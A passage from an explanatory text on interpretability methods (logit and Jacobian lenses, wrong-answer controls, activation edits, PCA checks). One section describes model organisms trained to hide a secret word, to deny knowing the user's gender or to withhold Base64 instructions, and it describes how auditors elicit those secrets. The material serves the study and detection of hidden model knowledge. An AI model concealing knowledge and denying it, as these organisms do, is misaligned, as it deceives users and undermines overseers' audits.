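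### A wrong answer as a control

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, used a different control, based on plausible wrong answers. They gave 400 questions to Gemma 3 4B, told it to think step by step, and kept the 258 it answered correctly. They then looked for the final answer in the hidden states of the question, before the model had written any reasoning. They counted an answer as readable if a lens ranked it first at any layer and any token, which gives it many chances to appear by luck. They therefore also looked for a plausible wrong answer to each question, such as "Lisbon" where the answer was "Madrid".

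With the Jacobian lens, the right answer was readable for 92 percent of questions about a single fact, 43 percent of those that combine two facts and 63 percent of those that require several deductions. The wrong answer was readable for at most 5 percent of each type. For puzzles about ordering objects, the right answer was readable in only 5 percent, while a wrong one was readable in 16 to 20 percent, depending on the lens. So the model seems to solve these puzzles while writing. For the other questions, the answer was often present early, but the readings don't show that the model used it, because this part of the study involved no edits.

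### When two decoders disagree

Known answers also help in comparing decoders. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied Huginn, one of the looped models mentioned earlier. Huginn has two opening blocks, four blocks that it runs repeatedly (16 times in this study) and two closing blocks. The researchers gave it small calculations such as (9 + 8) × 2 and asked for the answer without any working. They decoded the same hidden states with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first passes them through the two closing blocks.

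After the first repeated block, the logit lens gave digits, while the coda lens gave "answer" and "clarification". After the fourth, the logit lens gave "inc", "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave the digits 6, 5 and 1. Someone who tested only one block would have concluded that one lens was better overall. Lu and colleagues recommend checking a lens separately for each layer.

Lu and colleagues then looked for intermediate results in 67 calculations that Huginn got right. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, 6 should rise in the ranking before 7 if the model works step by step. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few repetitions, and 7 generally ranked higher, although the order changed around the sixth repetition in most examples. They found little evidence of step-by-step calculation.

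The paper's main comparison uses each decoder only after the block where its output best matched the model's final prediction. This is a reasonable way to avoid noise, but it favours the final answer over intermediate results. However, the paper reports no step-by-step pattern after the other repeated blocks either. More generally, nobody knows whether Huginn computes the intermediate result 6 at all. If a lens doesn't show an intermediate step, the lens may have failed to detect it, or the model may have reached the answer in another way.

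### Models with a secret

Researchers can be surer of what a model contains if they train it to have a certain flaw or secret. They call such a model a model organism. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds. Two are based on Gemma 2 9B. One of these gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it, and the other answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. The third kind, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follows instructions written in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, but refuses to reveal their contents.

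A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret. In some trials it received only a prompt and the model's reply. In others it also received the top tokens from the logit lens or information from a sparse autoencoder. The auditor received up to 200 lens tokens at a time, so the lens could be useful without ranking the secret first.

On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder both improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. Tokens were more useful than written descriptions of the autoencoder's directions. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the original models, which had no secrets. The control readings didn't help and sometimes misled the auditor, except in the Base64 setting, where the original Llama could already decode some of the instructions. This shows that most of the improvement came from the secret and not from a longer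 list of clues.

When the prompts asked for the secret directly, a much simpler method did better than the logit lens. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. With this method or a variant in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation, the auditor was right more than 90 percent of the time for gender and Base64. The logit lens also improved on the replies alone in these two settings, but by less. No method worked well on direct questions about the secret word.

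Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker result by noting that a model can refuse to answer without recalling its secret. The hidden states may then not contain the secret, in which case no lens could find it. A question that makes the model use the secret is therefore a fairer test of a lens than one that asks for it.

The best depth depended on the secret. For the two models based on Gemma, which has 42 layers, the researchers tried different layers and chose layer 32 for the secret word and layer 23 for gender. For the word, they read the tokens that mark the start of the model's reply, and for gender, they read the first-person pronouns in the question. For Llama, they used layer 50 of 80 because it was the only one with a published sparse autoencoder. These choices support starting in the middle and later layers, but they don't show which depth would suit an unknown secret.

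### Why these successes may not carry over

A test model can be easier to read than a model that acquired the same behaviour in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues had already found that narrow training shifts all of a model's hidden states towards the training topic. The same problem affected an earlier draft of the study on secrets, in which the secret-word and gender models were trained only on texts related to their secrets. This made the logit lens and similar methods unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. The researchers then added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data and repeated the tests.

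In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They built 61 model organisms from two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, using seven training techniques. They made 96 more by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. They looked for the trained behaviours with the logit lens, the Jacobian lens, steering (adding a vector to the hidden states and reading what the model writes) and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about hidden states.

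How easily these methods found a behaviour depended strongly on the behaviour itself, the underlying model, the training objective and how the researchers generated the training data. Large differences remained even between organisms that showed the behaviour equally strongly. Researchers usually make organisms by fine-tuning a finished model on examples of the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues also mixed such examples into a stage of OLMo's normal training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice. Both this method and distillation often made the behaviour harder to find.

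As the post on *The Model Organism Lottery* explains, the methods by default read the difference between the organism and the same model without the trained behaviour. Someone auditing a finished commercial model may not have this advantage, because it requires an earlier version to subtract. The researchers also tried the methods, except for steering, without this comparison.

Training can also damage a test model in ways unrelated to the secret. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that existing organisms follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than the models they came from, and that some repeat their training data unprompted. A lens might then reveal the training data but not the mechanism that produces the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that an organism should reliably show its behaviour, keep its general abilities, and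 have outputs and hidden states without obvious signs of artificial training. Testing on an organism that meets only the first condition can overestimate how well a lens works.

### Adding, removing and swapping

Known-answer tests show how well a lens works in general. To test one particular reading, researchers can edit the hidden state and let the rest of the model run. Let b and p be the directions for "Berlin" and "Paris", and h · b the projection of the hidden state h onto b. The three basic edits are:

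- adding a direction, h + a p, where a sets the strength
- removing a direction, h − (h · b) b
- swapping two directions, h − (h · b) b + (h · b) p

In the toy vocabulary of "Berlin", "Paris" and "city", take b = (1, 0, 0), p = (0, 1, 0) and a hidden state of (3, 0, 2). The edits change the lens's reading as follows:

| Edit | New hidden state | Berlin | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0, 2) | 77% | 4% |
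| Add 4 p | (3, 4, 2) | 23% | 44% |
| Remove b | (0, 0, 2) | 33% | 33% |
| Swap b for p | (0, 3, 2) | 4% | 77% |

The results here follow from the arithmetic, so they test nothing. The same can be true of a real model. If we add the W_U vector for "Tokyo" to the hidden state at the last token, the residual stream carries it to the output and the model outputs "Tokyo". In Gemma 3 4B, Zahedi and colleagues could make at least 90 percent of such edits succeed from layers 6 to 8 onwards, depending on the task. Their success doesn't show that the model was thinking about Tokyo or would reason with it.

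A better test is to change one concept and check whether another changes with it. If swapping "France" for "Japan" changes the capital from "Paris" to "Tokyo", later layers must have used the new country to compute the answer. The experiment on Claude that swapped the J-lens vectors of unstated steps was a test of this kind.

If adding a direction changes the model's answer, later layers can respond to that direction. A change after removing it means that the model depended on it in that run, or that the removal damaged something else. Only a comparison with random directions of the same length can rule out general damage. Even an effect specific to the direction doesn't prove that its label is right. Marks and Tegmark, for example, could shift a model's answers about truth with a direction derived from texts that mostly contained no claims.

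### Layer 13 and layer 14 in Llama 2

*Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* describes one of the earliest edits based on a lens reading. For the prompt "The capital of Germany is", English words related to the question first appeared in the readings at layer 14. The researcher multiplied the attention block's output for "Croissant, Cheese, Baguette" by 0.7 and added it to the attention output for the Germany prompt.

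Making this edit at layer 14 led the model to continue with "the city of Paris", while making it at layer 13 led to "the most popular city in the world". After the layer 14 edit, the readings at layer 19 included "France" alongside "Germany" and "Capital", so the lens also showed a plausible route from the edit to the answer.

The edit affected more than Germany. As the model kept writing with the edit in place, it also gave Paris as the capital of France and of the United States. Adding the vector therefore seems to have favoured France or Paris in general rather than replacing one country with another.

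The edit at layer 13 may have failed because the model doesn't use information about countries there, or because the attention output for the French foods didn't yet contain much about France. The researcher chose the factor of 0.7 by trial and reported results for only a few prompts, with no random vectors for comparison. The experiment shows that a lens can suggest a good place for an edit, but testing one pair of layers isn't enough to tell how reliable such suggestions are.

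### Texas in two places

*MicroLens* is a viewer for running this kind of test routinely. It shows the usual grid of logit lens or Jacobian lens readings and lets the user edit any hidden state and rerun the layers above it. Zahedi and colleagues used it to study prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B.

For questions about US cities, the state was typically among the Jacobian lens's top five tokens at the city's name from layer 7, but it didn't reach the logit lens's top five until layer 22. Replacing the "Texas" direction with the "California" direction at "Dallas" changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Across 40 such pairs, the swap gave the right new capital 92 percent of the time with Jacobian lens directions and 38 percent with logit lens directions, while random edits never worked. For cities in other countries, the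 swap succeeded 98 percent of the time with Jacobian lens directions and 25 percent with logit lens directions.

The questions about other countries show why reading alone isn't enough. At the last token, the capital usually became readable no later than the country, which would fit a memorised direct link from city to capital. But swapping the country nearly always changed the capital, so the model can use the country. A strong edit may, however, make the model compute the answer in a way it normally doesn't.

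"Texas" also became readable at the last token, from layer 23. Swapping it for "California" there gave the right new capital at most 8 percent of the time. In the Dallas example, the model answered "California" instead. The researchers conclude that the model uses "Texas" at the city's name but not at the last token. This is plausible, but the edit may have pushed "California" into the output before later layers could use it. Removing "Texas" at the last token without adding another state would help distinguish these explanations.

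An edit can also test whether a lens has found the right positions. For the atomic numbers, *Reading Between the Dots* took pairs of questions that differed only in the first element and replaced the attention keys and values stored at the dots with those from the other question. Replacing them at all 53 filler positions raised the other question's answer by 70 ranks. Replacing only the 12 where the lens had found the first number raised it by 65 ranks, while replacing the other 41 raised it by only 12, so the lens had found the positions that mattered most. Even so, replacing all 53 made the model give the other answer only 7 percent of the time.

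### Why a failed edit is ambiguous

If an edit changes nothing, the model may not use the concept, but the edit may also have come too late. In the country examples, replacing the whole hidden state of "Russia" with that of "Japan" changed the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo" up to layer 21. From layer 22 on, it had no effect, because later tokens had already received the information needed for the answer.

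The direction can also be wrong. When Zahedi and colleagues used either lens to swap words in prompts that ask for an antonym or a French translation, at most 7 percent of the swaps worked. Copying the whole hidden state worked 80 to 88 percent of the time, so the hidden state contained what the model needed. The Jacobian lens ranked these words about 200th at their own token in layer 4, whereas it ranked countries first or second almost from the start. Words with many meanings tended to rank worst, perhaps because the lens averages over contexts in which the same word has different effects.

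An edit can also be too small. The country swaps changed the hidden state by only 1 to 5 percent of its length, and when they failed, the model usually kept its original answer. If the same information is available at several positions, changing it at only one may not be enough.

Copying a whole hidden state from another prompt is a useful first step. If the copy has no effect, a smaller edit at the same position and layer probably won't either, so a failed swap there is little evidence against the reading. If the copy has an effect and the swap doesn't, the problem is more likely to be the direction or its strength. But a copy brings in everything that differs between the prompts, so its success doesn't support any particular label.

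### Checking one principal component

We can combine the same tests to check a principal component. As an invented example, suppose we have 200 prompts such as "The capital of the country containing Hamburg is", half with German cities and half with French ones. We run PCA on the hidden states at the city's name in a middle layer. On the second component, the German cities score high and the French ones low. The logit lens gives "German" and "Berlin" at one end and "French" and "Paris" at the other, so we propose the label "country".

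First, we test whether the component is stable by drawing 200 prompts with replacement from the original 200 and running PCA again. We repeat this 100 times and compute the cosine similarity between the original component and each new one, ignoring the sign. As a rule of thumb, the component is stable if the similarity is usually above 0.9. This test catches components that depend on a few unusual prompts. Two components with similar variances can swap places or mix, so we should also check whether the original component lies in the plane spanned by the two new ones. If several prompts use the same city, it is better to resample cities rather than individual prompts.

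Next, we compare the component with chance. Reading random directions through the same lens, as described earlier, catches lists that look coherent only because of how W_U arranges the vocabulary. Shuffling the labels "German" and "French" among the prompts tests whether the component separates the two groups better than chance would. This matters most in small samples. With two German and two French prompts, a meaningless component has a one in three chance of separating them perfectly. Four hidden states can have three components, and if we treat the components as independent, the chance that at least one separates the groups perfectly is about 70 percent. With ten prompts of each kind, the chance for one component is about 1 in 92,000. If we picked the component because it separated the groups best, we have to pick the best one again after every shuffle.

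We can also shuffle the token lists and ask someone who doesn't know which list belongs to which component to match them to the prompts at each end. If they can't, the label probably comes more from the reader's imagination than from the tokens.

Then we read the component v with a second lens. For the Jacobian lens, we multiply v by J_l before applying the gains and W_U, which gives the scores

W_U (γ ⊙ J_l v)

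Comparing the words from two lenses catches those that appear only because the layer uses different coordinates from the output. If both lenses give sensible but different words, we should keep both labels for the remaining checks, since the Huginn results show that either lens can be wrong at some layers. Agreement between the lenses supports a reading but doesn't prove it, because both depend on W_U and its vocabulary.

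The fourth check uses new prompts. We keep the mean, the direction, its sign and the dividing line between the groups fixed, then compute scores for prompts with other cities and other wording. This catches components that work only for the original template. It also catches wrong labels if some prompts separate the possible meanings. For example, Zurich is German-speaking and Geneva is French-speaking, but both are in Switzerland. If Zurich scores like Hamburg and Geneva like Lyon, "language" is a better label than "country".

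Finally, we intervene on the hidden state to catch components that vary with the country without influencing the answer. Suppose the French prompts have an average score of −6 and the prompt about Hamburg has a score of 5. Subtracting 11 v from its hidden state gives it a typical French score and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. If the model uses the component to represent the country, the capital should change to Paris, and in a prompt about the currency used before the euro, the answer should change from the mark to the franc. Answers that don't depend on the country should stay the same. Steps of the same length along random directions, or along another component with similar variance, should have much less effect.

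If the intervention fails, we copy the whole hidden state from a French prompt. If that fails too, we have probably chosen the wrong layer or position and should repeat the test at another one. If the copy works, the model's answer depends at least partly on something outside the component, and we can say only that the component separates German from French prompts.
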